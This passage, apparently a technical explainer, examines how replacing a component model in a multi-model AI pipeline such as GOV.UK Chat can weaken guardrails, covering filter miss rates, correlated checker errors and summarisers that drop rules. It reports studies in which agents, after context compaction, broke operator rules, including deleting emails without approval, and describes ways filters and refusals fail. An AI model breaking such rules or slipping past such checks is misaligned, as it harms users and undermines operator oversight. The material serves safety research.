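# How replacing one model in a multi-model AI system can weaken its guardrails

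## How a multi-model pipeline works and where its guardrails sit

Many AI products that look like a single chatbot are chains of several models joined by ordinary code. One model may search a store of documents, another summarize the results and another write the reply, while others check the user's question or the finished text. Engineers call the chain a pipeline, and each model in it is a component model. A guardrail is any measure meant to stop unacceptable input or output, such as a filter, an instruction in a prompt or a model's refusal to answer. Operators often replace component models because better or cheaper ones appear or suppliers withdraw old ones. Such a replacement, or swap, can let wrong or harmful text past guardrails that used to catch it, even when the new model scores better than the old one when each is tested alone.

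GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about public services, is an unusually well documented pipeline because the Government Digital Service, which built it and runs the GOV.UK website, has published many of its design decisions. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it fetches documents for each request and has a model answer from them rather than from memory alone. It opened to users of the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions during a quiet release that began in March, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The app had 563,000 registered users at the time, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

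### The path of one request

Few products have every stage below as a separate model, but the usual order is this.

| Stage | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | The user's words | The same words, or a refusal |
| Rewriting or routing | The question and any earlier conversation | A clearer question, or a label that determines the next step |
| Retrieval | The question | The most relevant passages from a document store |
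| Summarisation | Long passages or a long conversation | A shorter text |
| Phrasing | The question, the passages or summary, and standing instructions | A draft answer |
| Output check | The draft answer | The answer, or a refusal |

Suppose someone asks GOV.UK Chat how to apply for a UTR, the reference number that identifies a taxpayer. This example comes from *GOV.UK Chat*, a technical record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025. Ordinary code first searches the question for patterns typical of personal data, such as a string of 16 digits or text with an @ sign in the middle. If it finds one, the system rejects the question and tells the user. This check doesn't use a model, so replacing one can't change it. The other input check, JailbreakChecker, does depend on a model. The developers explain in *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* that it sends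 the question to a language model and gets back a pass or a fail. A fail means that the user seems to be attempting a jailbreak, which is an effort to manipulate the system into producing something its operator forbids.

The question router then classifies the request by intent, for example as a greeting, a request for personal advice, or a question that official guidance can answer. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the developers give a language model a fixed set of response strategies as tools, and the model calls the one that fits. Routing improves the answers and also acts as a guardrail, because a harmful or irrelevant question goes to a strategy that never tries to answer it. Other pipelines have a model rewrite the question at this point, turning a follow-up like "and if I'm self-employed?" into a complete sentence that a search can use.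 DSIT lists no separate rewriting job for GOV.UK Chat. When a question is ambiguous, GOV.UK Chat can ask the user to clarify it.

Most of the retrieval work happens before a user asks a question. When a department publishes a page, the system splits it into chunks along its headings. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, which the system stores in a search index. When the UTR question arrives, the same model converts it into numbers too, and the index returns the chunks whose numbers are closest. *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025) describes this sequence. A re-ranking layer then reorders the results using weights for each document type, so that current and authoritative guidance ranks highest. The index covers about 100,000 of GOV.UK's more than 700,000 pages, because the team's code removes document types likely to contain personal data, along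 with other unsuitable content. The embedding model is Amazon's Titan, which the team chose for its balance of quality and efficiency.

GOV.UK Chat has no documented separate summariser. DSIT calls the answers summaries of guidance, and the model that writes them does the condensing. Other systems summarise in a separate stage, which the supplier sometimes runs. For example, OpenAI's Agents API, a service for building AI systems that carry out long tasks, includes "context compaction", which shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep working on it.

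In the step that the Government Digital Service calls generation, the phrasing model receives the question, the retrieved chunks with their page descriptions and headings, and a system prompt (the developers' standing instructions). Under these instructions, it must answer only from GOV.UK guidance. It must also cite the content it uses, and it gives a partial answer when the guidance covers only part of a question.

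The draft then goes to a language model again, this time with numbered rules that forbid content such as personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. The model lists any rules the draft breaks, and the user sees the answer only if it passes. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average in testing, which is a noticeable wait. The team has considered showing each answer while the model is still writing it, but according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), that would mean redesigning some of the guardrails.

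In October 2025 one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, handled routing, answering and checking answers, in separate calls with separate prompts. Replacing it everywhere would have changed both the answering and the checking at once. The pipeline may since have come to use a wider mix of models. In March 2026 the lead product manager, Sam Dub, told a reader that the team used smaller models wherever possible.

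### GOV.UK Chat's move from OpenAI to Anthropic

In the design in *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024), an OpenAI model wrote the answers and another OpenAI model probably produced the embeddings. *Output guardrails* (2024) records that the developers added an output check a few months later, in July 2024, after red-teamers (testers who attack a system on purpose) exposed problems that the developers did not think they could fix by rewording prompts. The check was a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o after each answer, with all the rules in one prompt. A separate call for each rule would have been more transparent and flexible, but also slower and more expensive. The developers had a pilot to launch and used the single call, though they knew that a long combined prompt carried its own risk of failure.

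OpenAI's embedding model was still in place in March 2025. By July, Claude models were writing the answers and the embeddings came through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, according to *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025). That October, Baroness Lloyd (2025) told the House of Lords on the government's behalf that the criteria for choosing a model were performance, security, data protection, cost and alignment with government standards (*Electronic Government*). The team had replaced its retrieval, answering and checking models within about fifteen months of adding its first output guardrail.

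The official accounts of GOV.UK Chat report no loss of safety from this change, so the system is useful here only as an example of what a multi-model pipeline contains. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and the guardrails stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts in two public pilots. The jailbreak figure does not settle whether the swap itself was safe, because it pools both pilots, which prevents a before-and-after comparison, and can include only the attempts that were recognised. The team wrote in the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that jailbreaking remained possible despite its safeguards, and DSIT repeated the warning a year later, after tests with the government's AI Security Institute.

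### Built guardrails and unwritten ones

Much of GOV.UK Chat's protection is easy to list because someone designed it: the pattern check for personal data, the jailbreak check, the router's categories, the excluded document types, the instructions in the system prompt and the rules for the output check. Many systems also have thresholds, such as a similarity score below which a retriever may discard a passage. Such a threshold suits the scoring scale of one embedding model, which is why a post on a software company's forum, *Pega Knowledge Buddy Settings Update needed for new Titan embeddings model*, tells customers to reset theirs.

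Other protection comes from a particular model's undocumented habits. A phrasing model might decline to recommend a dose of medicine, or tell the user to see a pharmacist, without any instruction to do so. The developers never see a bad answer about doses, so they never write a rule about doses. The habit came from the supplier's training, so a replacement model may not have it.

A weak retriever can protect users by accident. Suppose a document store contains a forgotten page of dangerous advice. The embedding model ranks the page fortieth for the questions it would answer, and the pipeline passes on only the top ten results, so the page never reaches a user. A better embedding model might rank it third. GOV.UK Chat's weights for document types are a deliberate defence against this kind of problem, but the low rank in this example is luck, and replacing the model could remove the protection.

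Reading the code and prompts reveals the guardrails that developers built, but not the unwritten ones. Those show only in the system's behaviour, usually when someone sends the same requests to the old and new systems and compares the outputs.

### How a model comes to be replaced

The easiest swap to manage is an upgrade that the operator chooses. The operator picks the date, can test for as long as it likes and can keep the old model ready in case something goes wrong. The Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat so that it could use new models as they became available.

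When a provider retires a model, customers can't choose how long to keep using it. Amazon ended access to Claude Sonnet 4 on Bedrock on 14 October 2026, and requests to the model now fail, according to AWS's *Claude Sonnet 4*. The model had been available for less than seventeen months. Its identifier matches the one in DSIT's record, so any part of GOV.UK Chat that still relied on it by then had to switch to another model. Retirement dates also vary by platform. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 15 June 2026 for the same model on the platforms that Anthropic operates itself, where it promises at least 60 days' notice. GPT-4o, the model behind GOV.UK Chat's first output guardrail, leaves OpenAI's standard service on 14 January 2027. OpenAI announced this three months ahead, although it currently promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance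 requires a faster timeline.

Providers also change models without any action by the customer. In OpenAI's service, the name "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's *Chat Latest* warns that this model will change regularly. It changed in both August and October 2026. OpenAI announces these changes, but a customer who misses the announcement may not notice, because the pipeline's code stays the same while a different model produces the answers. Choosing a fixed version, or snapshot, removes most of this risk, though perhaps not all, because the provider can still alter the software around the model. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in how two of its models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, took in images, and OpenAI's *Changelog* advised customers who send images to run their evaluations again.

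To cut costs, an operator may also move a stage to a smaller model or to a compressed copy of the same one, such as a copy that stores the model's internal numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Filters are an obvious place to save money because they have to read every draft answer, and GPT-6 Luna costs a twentieth as much as GPT-6 Sol for each word it reads. A model's retirement can also lead operators to a smaller model, since OpenAI recommends Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o.

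Finally, the model that answers a user can change without anyone replacing the main model. Some products have a router that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, so a new router changes which model answers which question. Many also keep a fallback model for when the usual one is overloaded or unavailable. During an outage, the fallback may answer everyone, and if the team tuned its filters only on the usual model's answers, it has little idea how well they work on the fallback's.

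### Miss rate, false alarm rate and leak rate

Judging any of these swaps requires three numbers, which are easy to confuse because each is a share of a different total. Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests. Its phrasing model drafts 9,900 acceptable answers and 100 unacceptable ones, and a single output filter checks them all.

The filter catches 95 of the 100 unacceptable drafts and lets 5 through, so its miss rate, the share of unacceptable items it lets through, is 5%. It also blocks 198 of the 9,900 acceptable drafts, so its false alarm rate, the share of acceptable items it blocks, is 2%. The leak rate is the share of all requests for which unacceptable output reaches the user after every check. Here it is 5 out of 10,000, or 0.05%.

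With one filter, the leak rate is the share of unacceptable drafts multiplied by the filter's miss rate, or 1% × 5% = 0.05%. Testing the filter alone measures only the second of these. If a new phrasing model produced 300 unacceptable drafts instead of 100, and the filter still missed 5% of them, 15 would get through and the leak rate would triple.

False alarms matter too. In the example, about two thirds of the 293 answers the filter blocks are fine. GOV.UK Chat's developers had to weigh false alarms against misses when they added their GPT-4o check in 2024. They paid particular attention to the false alarm rate because blocking good answers would make the service less useful, and they judged some misses acceptable in a closed pilot. Misses are less acceptable in a service open to every user of a national app.

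## Why a system can become less safe when one part is replaced

The calculation above tripled the number of unacceptable drafts but kept the filter's miss rate at 5%. In practice, a filter's miss rate usually varies with the type of failure. A filter that catches nearly every explicit threat may miss most politely worded ones, so its overall miss rate depends on the mix of failures that reach it. A new phrasing model changes that mix, which changes the overall miss rate even though the filter is the same.

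To allow for this, the leak rate has to be a sum over kinds of failure:

leak rate = (g₁ × m₁) + (g₂ × m₂) + …

Here g₁ is the share of all requests on which the phrasing model produces the first kind of failure, and m₁ is the share of those failures that the filter misses. Each other kind of failure adds its own product of g and m.

### A safer model in a less safe system

In an invented example, the old phrasing model produces unacceptable text on 2% of requests and the filter misses 5% of it, so the leak rate is 0.1%. The new model produces unacceptable text on 1% of requests, but in a subtler form. The old model would recommend a dangerous dose outright, while the new one gives an ordinary dose and leaves out the warning about who should not take it. The filter misses 20% of the new model's failures, so the leak rate rises to 0.2% and the system becomes less safe, even though the new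 model is safer than the old one.

Splitting the failures into blatant and subtle ones shows where the extra leaks come from. In this table, the filter misses 2% of blatant failures and 26% of subtle ones, whichever model wrote them.

| Per 100,000 requests | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant failures produced | 1,750 | 250 |
| Subtle failures produced | 250 | 750 |
| Blatant failures that leak | 35 | 5 |
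| Subtle failures that leak | 65 | 195 |
| All leaks | 100 | 200 |

The doubling appears only when someone runs the new model's own failures through the filter, so the two obvious tests would miss it. Testing the new model alone would show half as many failures as before. Re-running the filter's existing test set would give the same 5% miss rate, because that set contains the old model's failures.

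A model that produces half as many failures improves the system only if the filter's miss rate less than doubles. That miss rate is hard to measure, particularly when the new model fails in ways the old one never did, because nobody has examples of those failures to test the filter with. The formula also counts every leak equally. Subtle failures may do less harm than blatant ones, or more if users are less likely to notice them, so the operator has to judge how harmful each kind is before comparing the totals.

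### Two checks that miss the same cases

Operators often add a second check to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each check misses 10% of unacceptable answers. If their errors are independent, the second check catches 90% of the answers the first one misses, so only 1% get past both. If both checks miss the same answers, 10% get past both. Testing each check alone can't distinguish these two situations.

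Real pairs usually fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula for the share of cases that two checkers both get wrong:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The checkers' individual error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 when the errors are independent and, for checkers with equal error rates, 1 when the errors always coincide. If both checkers miss 10% of cases, the formula gives a shared miss rate of 1% + 9% × ρ. If they miss 10% and 5%, the shared miss rate can range from 0.5% when the errors are independent to 5% when they overlap completely, a tenfold difference between pairs with the same individual error rates.

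To measure how much real models overlap, Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models (which anyone can download) judge whether statements were true. They used a simple classifier to read each judgement from the model's internal activity. On one version of this test, the average correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. If two checks each missed 10% of what they should catch, those correlations would let 4.2% and 3.3% past both, compared with 1% if the checks were independent. In practice, mixing families helped little. Both models accepted 8.9% of false statements in mixed pairs and 9.8% in same-family pairs. A second version of the test reversed the order, with 8.9% for mixed pairs and 8.4% for same-family pairs.

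Judging whether a statement is true is a different task from spotting harmful text, but research on other tasks also finds that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase.

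Upgrading one check can therefore weaken the pair. Suppose two checks each miss 100 of 1,000 unacceptable answers, but only 10 of the same ones, so 1% get through. The operator replaces the second check with a better model that misses only 60. The new model comes from the same family as the first check, which also misses 30 of those 60, so 3% now get through. The correlation between their misses is about 0.34, slightly below the same-family average that Gorbett and colleagues measured.

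Two checks can also miss the same cases when they have nothing in common, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose the system in the table above had a second filter from a different supplier, with the same miss rates of 2% and 26%, and the two filters erred independently within each kind of failure. The old model's leaks would fall from 100 to about 18, and the new model's from 200 to about 51. The second filter is clearly worth having, but with it in place, replacing the model nearly triples the leaks instead of doubling them.

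The overlap may be worst when a model checks its own work. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman et al., 2026) tested six models on harmful requests in Bangla and simulated a simple self-check, in which the model first classifies a request and refuses it if it looks harmful. For requests in Bangla script, the self-check reduced the share that the models helped with from 35.8% to 30.2%. As classifiers, the models underestimated harm so often that most unsafe requests passed the check. The best of three separate guard models (models trained specifically as filters) reduced the share to 16.5%, though some guard models also blocked many messages that were merely offensive and deserved an answer.

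GOV.UK Chat uses one model for both answering and checking, which raises the same concern. Separate prompts may reduce the overlap, but the size of the reduction has to be measured. Replacing such a model in both roles also changes both factors in the leak-rate formula, so a good result for the old combination is weak evidence about the new one.

### Improvements that make a system worse

Replacing a model can similarly degrade a pipeline that has no filter. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call a replacement a "self-defeating improvement" if it scores better on its own test but worsens a later model's results, even after engineers retrain the later model on its new inputs.

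Wu and colleagues experimented with a system of the kind a self-driving car might have. The first model compares the pictures from two cameras and estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between them. Ordinary code converts the disparities into distances and builds a three-dimensional map of points, and separate models then detect cars and pedestrians in that map. The researchers trained one disparity model to minimise errors in distance and a replacement to minimise errors in disparity. They scored both on disparity, and the replacement had the lower average error, 1.21 against 1.28.

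The detectors got worse anyway. Wu and colleagues tried two types of detector and retrained each on the replacement's output. Average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed and false detections, fell from 39.91 to 38.75 for one car detector and from 33.64 to 32.78 for the other. One pedestrian detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64. The other pedestrian detector's score was almost unchanged, but it lost about two points on a version of the measure that scores positions as seen from above.

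To explain such results, Wu and colleagues divide the later model's avoidable error into three parts:

avoidable error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Upstream error is the error that would remain even with the best possible later model, because the earlier model has lost information the task needs. This probably explains the result for cars. The replacement's error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that, and most cars in the test were relatively far away. Retraining the detector wouldn't fix this, because a detector can't recover detail that never reaches it. Similarly, a guardrail filter that reads only a summary can't catch a dangerous sentence that the summariser has dropped.

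Approximation error occurs when the later model is too simple a type of model to use the better input. For example, a classifier that can only separate two groups with a straight line may do worse when more accurate inputs arrange the groups so that no straight line can separate them. Estimation error occurs when the type of model is suitable but the training data are too few or too noisy. One or both of these errors probably harmed the pedestrian detectors. The test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the replacement was better, but the detectors were trained on pedestrians at every distance, including faraway ones that the replacement rendered badly.

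When Wu and colleagues trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the replacement did help, raising the first detector's score from 30.53 to 34.20 and the second's from 44.10 to 46.14. So retraining worked once someone had found the cause and changed the training data, but it only returned the first detector to roughly its original score of 34.42. Many operators of AI products can't retrain their filter at all, because they rent it from a supplier.

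Wu and colleagues describe another source of error, called compatibility error, that can arise when two earlier models feed a later one. The two models' errors may happen to cancel out, so correcting only one model leaves the other's errors no longer offset. Or an improved model may behave so much like the other that the later model no longer gets two different views of the same input. The pair of overlapping checks is a closely related case.

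In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) found similar effects when they corrected models' outputs by hand. They studied a system that captions photographs in three steps. A detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model that isn't given the picture turns the words into possible captions, and a third model picks the best one. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model rated a teddy bear in glasses as so unlikely that it described a person instead.

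Nushi and colleagues call this behaviour non-monotonic error, meaning that improving a part doesn't always improve the whole. Over 1,000 images, correcting the activities in the detector's lists reduced the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. The difference is only seven images and could be chance. But correcting objects alone raised the share to 69.1%, and correcting both objects and activities raised it to only 68.0%, so the activity corrections didn't help there either. Correcting all three steps raised it to 86.9%.

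Some of these corrections also spoiled satisfactory captions. Engineers call this a regression, meaning that the new system fails on a case the old one handled correctly. Rising average performance can hide regressions, which is especially dangerous for guardrails because the cases that matter most are rare.

Both experiments measured accuracy, and neither included a safety filter. They show that a better part can make a pipeline of learned models worse, but not how often a swap weakens a guardrail. Neumann and Singh (2026) extend the idea to safety in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, using a conceptual argument rather than an experiment. They use "cascade" for how the parts of an AI system affect one another, and point out that one part can amplify, dampen or cancel the effect of another. In their example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling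 overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a classifier labels the result a mental health crisis, and the phrasing model responds as if to a crisis. The employee's momentary stress leads to a formal report, although each step worked roughly as its designers intended.

Neumann and Singh also stress that different companies control different parts and usually see only their own. A supplier that updates a phrasing model therefore cannot know which customers tuned a filter to the old model's mistakes.

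### When a separate filter makes the model interchangeable

Many engineers would say that a well-designed system avoids this problem because a separate filter checks every answer, so the model behind it can change freely. In *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026) argue that filters before and after a model enforce safety rules independently of it, which "allows safety guarantees to hold across different model configurations". Their case studies report accuracy, speed and cost, so they don't test this claim.

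Replacing a model doesn't weaken a guardrail that applies a fixed rule to a fixed format. Suppose a customer-service system can issue a refund only by filling in a form with an order number and an amount, and ordinary code rejects any amount above £100. The code will block every oversized refund, whichever model fills in the form and however often it requests one. The format must be fixed as well as the rule, because a rule that searches free text for 16 digits in a row will miss a card number if the new model writes it in groups of four.

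Fixed rules can even mean that replacing a model inside the guardrail makes little difference. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied Barbican, a gateway from their own research group that blocks prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads. Barbican's early stages send borderline inputs to a classifier, and the gateway blocks any that remain unresolved. In a test with 25,000 prompts, the classifier judged 1,342 of 7,453 borderline inputs harmless, but the gateway's rules let only 12 of those through. Even a classifier that called everything harmless could have let through only 152 inputs, all of them attacks.

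When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş put a much stronger classifier in the same position, the results barely changed, because the rules that limited the damage from a bad classifier also prevented a good one from helping. In their simulation with public classifiers, a stronger classifier also made little difference whenever the earlier stages passed on almost nothing but attacks. The classifier's quality does matter when it receives a more even mix of harmless and harmful inputs.

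Most filters that judge free text are learned models, and for these the claim is much weaker. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested the same guard models on answers from ten different models. One guard's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, ranged from 60.0 to 91.2 depending on which model had written the answers. Part of that range may come from how often each model wrote something harmful, which also affects F1. But *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) also found that answers from different models affect guardrails differently, and *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes guard models as sensitive to how a response is phrased.

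Some filters depend on the model they monitor. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a detector for hacking requests that reads the internal activity of one specific model. An operator who replaced that model would presumably need a new detector too.

Separating the filter from the model solves only part of the problem. Even if the filter always misses the same fraction of unacceptable answers, more will get through when a new model produces more of them. The model is fully interchangeable only if the filter catches everything that matters, and only filters that enforce simple rules come close to that.

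A swap can also make a system safer. In tests by Kabir and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini helped with 44.2% of harmful requests in Bangla script when it had no filter, and with 36.7% when it checked requests itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 helped with 24.3% without any filter, so changing the model would have reduced harmful help far more than adding the check did. Even the new model in the invented example could halve the leak rate, to 0.05%, if someone retuned the filter to miss no more than 5% of the new model's failures.

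## Replacing the model that summarises

The summariser determines how much content from the retrieved documents reaches the later models in a pipeline. A phrasing model can't repeat a warning or name a source that the summary left out. When the summariser shortens a conversation, it also determines which earlier instructions reach those models. Few operators would list a summariser among their guardrails, because its job is to save space.

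A summary can also weaken the output check. Some filters test whether an answer agrees with its source, and the operator may give the filter the summary as the source because it takes less compute to process than the original. An answer that omits a warning then agrees with a summary that omits the same warning. A new summariser can therefore raise both factors in the leak-rate formula, since the phrasing model makes more mistakes and the filter misses more of them.

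Omissions seem to be more common than invented statements, at least in medicine. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written summaries of patients' records, in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 invented statements. Omissions are also harder to detect. A checker can compare each statement in a summary with the original, but finding an omission requires judging what the summary should have included.

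### Rules that disappear from a summary

AI agents are models that act through tools such as email. To get through long tasks, they rely on compaction, which means summarising the conversation so far. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how compaction affects whether agents follow rules. Each test session opened with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of harmless work came a request that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. Ordinary code checked whether the agent's final action broke the rule. Chen ran nine of these tasks three times on each of seven models, both with the whole conversation in view and after one compaction.

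No model broke the rule when it was fully visible. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. GLM-5.1 still never broke it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in 19% of runs, GPT-5.4 mini in 41%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 in 59%. Chen had set a tight word limit for the summaries, which made them more likely to omit the rule. In a separate test, cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88% to 23%.

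Agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 runs where the summary dropped it and in none of the 90 where the summary kept it. Those totals include runs in which Chen tried to sabotage the summary, but a second scoring of 81 compaction runs by three judge models gave almost the same split, 40% and 0%. Chen also edited GLM-5.1's summaries. Without the rule in the summary, the agent broke it 60% of the time, and restoring the rule to the same summary brought this back to 0%.

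Five of the nine tasks tested company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English. Violations of these rose from 0% to 50%. The other four tested norms that models learn in training, such as not deleting a live database, and violations rose by only 6 percentage points. Trained refusals are part of the agent's model, but a company's rule may exist only in the text that the summariser rewrites. A test set of generally harmful requests would therefore miss most of the increase in violations.

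Some kinds of compression weaken trained refusals. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) used encoders that turn a request into lists of numbers instead of a shorter text. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 refused 62.8% of harmful requests in their original wording and 10.9% after compression. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a different encoder, the rate fell from 96.2% to 36.5%. They found that the compressed requests kept their meaning but no longer triggered the internal activity associated with refusing. The models were small and old, and the experiment compressed the user's whole request, which most such systems leave as plain text. The result matters mainly to operators considering this kind of compression.

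### Changing only the summariser

Nguyen and Lin's study and Chen's main experiment compare compressed text with the original. They show that compression can remove a guardrail, but not what happens when one summariser replaces another. To test this, Chen had three models write summaries and gave each model's summaries to three agents. The table shows how often the agents broke a company rule, with 15 runs for each combination.

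| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek agent | GLM agent | Claude agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

When GLM-5.1 did both jobs, there was one violation in 15 runs. Replacing only the summariser with Claude raised that to eight, with the same agent, rules and requests. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent, which slightly overstates the result because the agent also mattered. Across all three summarisers, the DeepSeek agent broke the rule in 25 of 45 runs and the Claude agent in 13. But the summariser made a bigger difference, as agents broke the rule in 27 of 45 runs with DeepSeek's summaries and in 4 with GLM's.

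GLM-5.1's good result also depended on the software around it. When Chen used the summarising component from LangMem, a memory library for agents, the model broke the rule in 14 of 20 runs.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how well three open-weight models preserve side constraints when summarising. Side constraints are a user's instructions about how to do a task, such as "draft emails but let me send them". The researchers inserted 15 of these into long conversations and gave each model the same summarising prompt. In sessions where an agent used tools, gpt-oss-120b kept 18.5% of the instructions, Gemma-4-E4B 12.5% and Qwen3-30B-A3B 2.1%. In everyday chats the order reversed, but no model kept more than 3.3%. Those chats were unusually hard to summarise because each was made by joining more than a hundred short conversations.

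The wording of the summarising prompt also mattered. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini a prompt with a dedicated section for constraints, the model kept 98% of the constraints in research sessions but only 6.7% in everyday chats. With a more general prompt, it kept 26% and 28% respectively. An operator therefore can't assume a prompt that works for one summariser, or one kind of conversation, will work for another.

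More capable models lose rules too. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each model summarised its own work, so the material differed and the comparison is less direct than Chen's. Salle and colleagues also tested a swap, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the summaries. On a test of reproducing research papers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about as well as before, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Those scores measure the quality of the work, not whether the rules survived.

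The most direct evidence on document summaries is older. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, had ten models summarise the same research and counted the conclusions that were broader than the original's. One medical abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide had worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "effective and safe" for that group and left out the doses and duration.

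On 100 medical abstracts, upgrading from Llama 2 70B to Llama 3.3 70B raised the net share of summaries that overgeneralised from 31% to 69%. The share rose from 30% for GPT-4 Turbo to 45% for ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 21% for ChatGPT-4.5. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies raised ChatGPT-4o's share to 60% but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 11% to 4%. The measure is strict, since it counts even a change from "was associated" to "is associated", and all these models are now out of date. The results still show that an upgrade, or a sensible-sounding instruction, can make a summariser worse at keeping the limits stated in the source.

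### How often a lost rule does harm

A lost rule does harm only if following a later request would break it. Every session in Chen's experiment ended with such a request, which is unusual in practice. Salle and colleagues let their agents carry on working after the first compaction and found few violations. Before the next compaction, agents broke a dropped rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a surviving rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 that the summary had kept (19%). In both comparisons, the difference between dropped and kept rules could be due to chance.

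These results are compatible with Chen's, because they measure different things. For one rule, an operator can estimate the leak rate before any output filter as

leak rate = a × d × b

Here a is the share of requests that would break the rule if the agent complied, b is the share of those requests that the agent carries out when the rule is missing, and d is the share of summaries that drop the rule. The formula assumes that agents always obey a rule they can see. In Chen's experiment a was 100%. Suppose a is 0.5% and b is 40% in a real product. A summariser that drops the rule 10% of the time gives a leak rate of 0.02%, and one that drops it 80% of the time gives 0.16%. Replacing the first summariser with the second multiplies the leak rate by eight, though it remains low.

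A low rate may still be unacceptable if the action is hard to undo. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to delete any until the user approved. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, when the user said something like "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of the 100. The instruction was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30. The sessions came from only 20 random starting points, each continued in five ways, so the 30% is a rough figure.

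Summaries seem especially likely to drop prohibitions. In the real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A user will probably notice a missing feature, but may not notice that a prohibition is missing until the agent has violated it.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

Chen's remedy is to pin the rules. The software stores them separately from the conversation and inserts them word for word after every compaction, so the summariser can't drop them. Pinning brought violations back to 0% for all seven models. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens (word fragments), less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token conversation. Pinning didn't make agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when the rule was in an ordinary, uncompacted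 conversation.

Putting a rule in the system prompt works equally well if the software never summarises that prompt. But some rules arrive later, from a user or a company document, and someone has to find them and remove them when they no longer apply. This work is probably the larger drawback of pinning. Pinning also requires a rule that someone can write down, so it can't protect unstated expectations.

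Wang and colleagues automated the search with a small model that reads each user message and adds any lasting instruction to a list, which the software attaches to the summary. The list kept at least 90% of the instructions in all three kinds of conversation. In everyday chats, asking the summariser to preserve them kept 38% at best. The extra model took up to 13 seconds for each 100,000 tokens of conversation. Replacing this model could also lose rules, in the same way as replacing the summariser.

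Pinning keeps a rule in the agent's context but can't guarantee that the agent obeys it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction after compaction in the email experiment, sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

### A leaflet that loses its age limit

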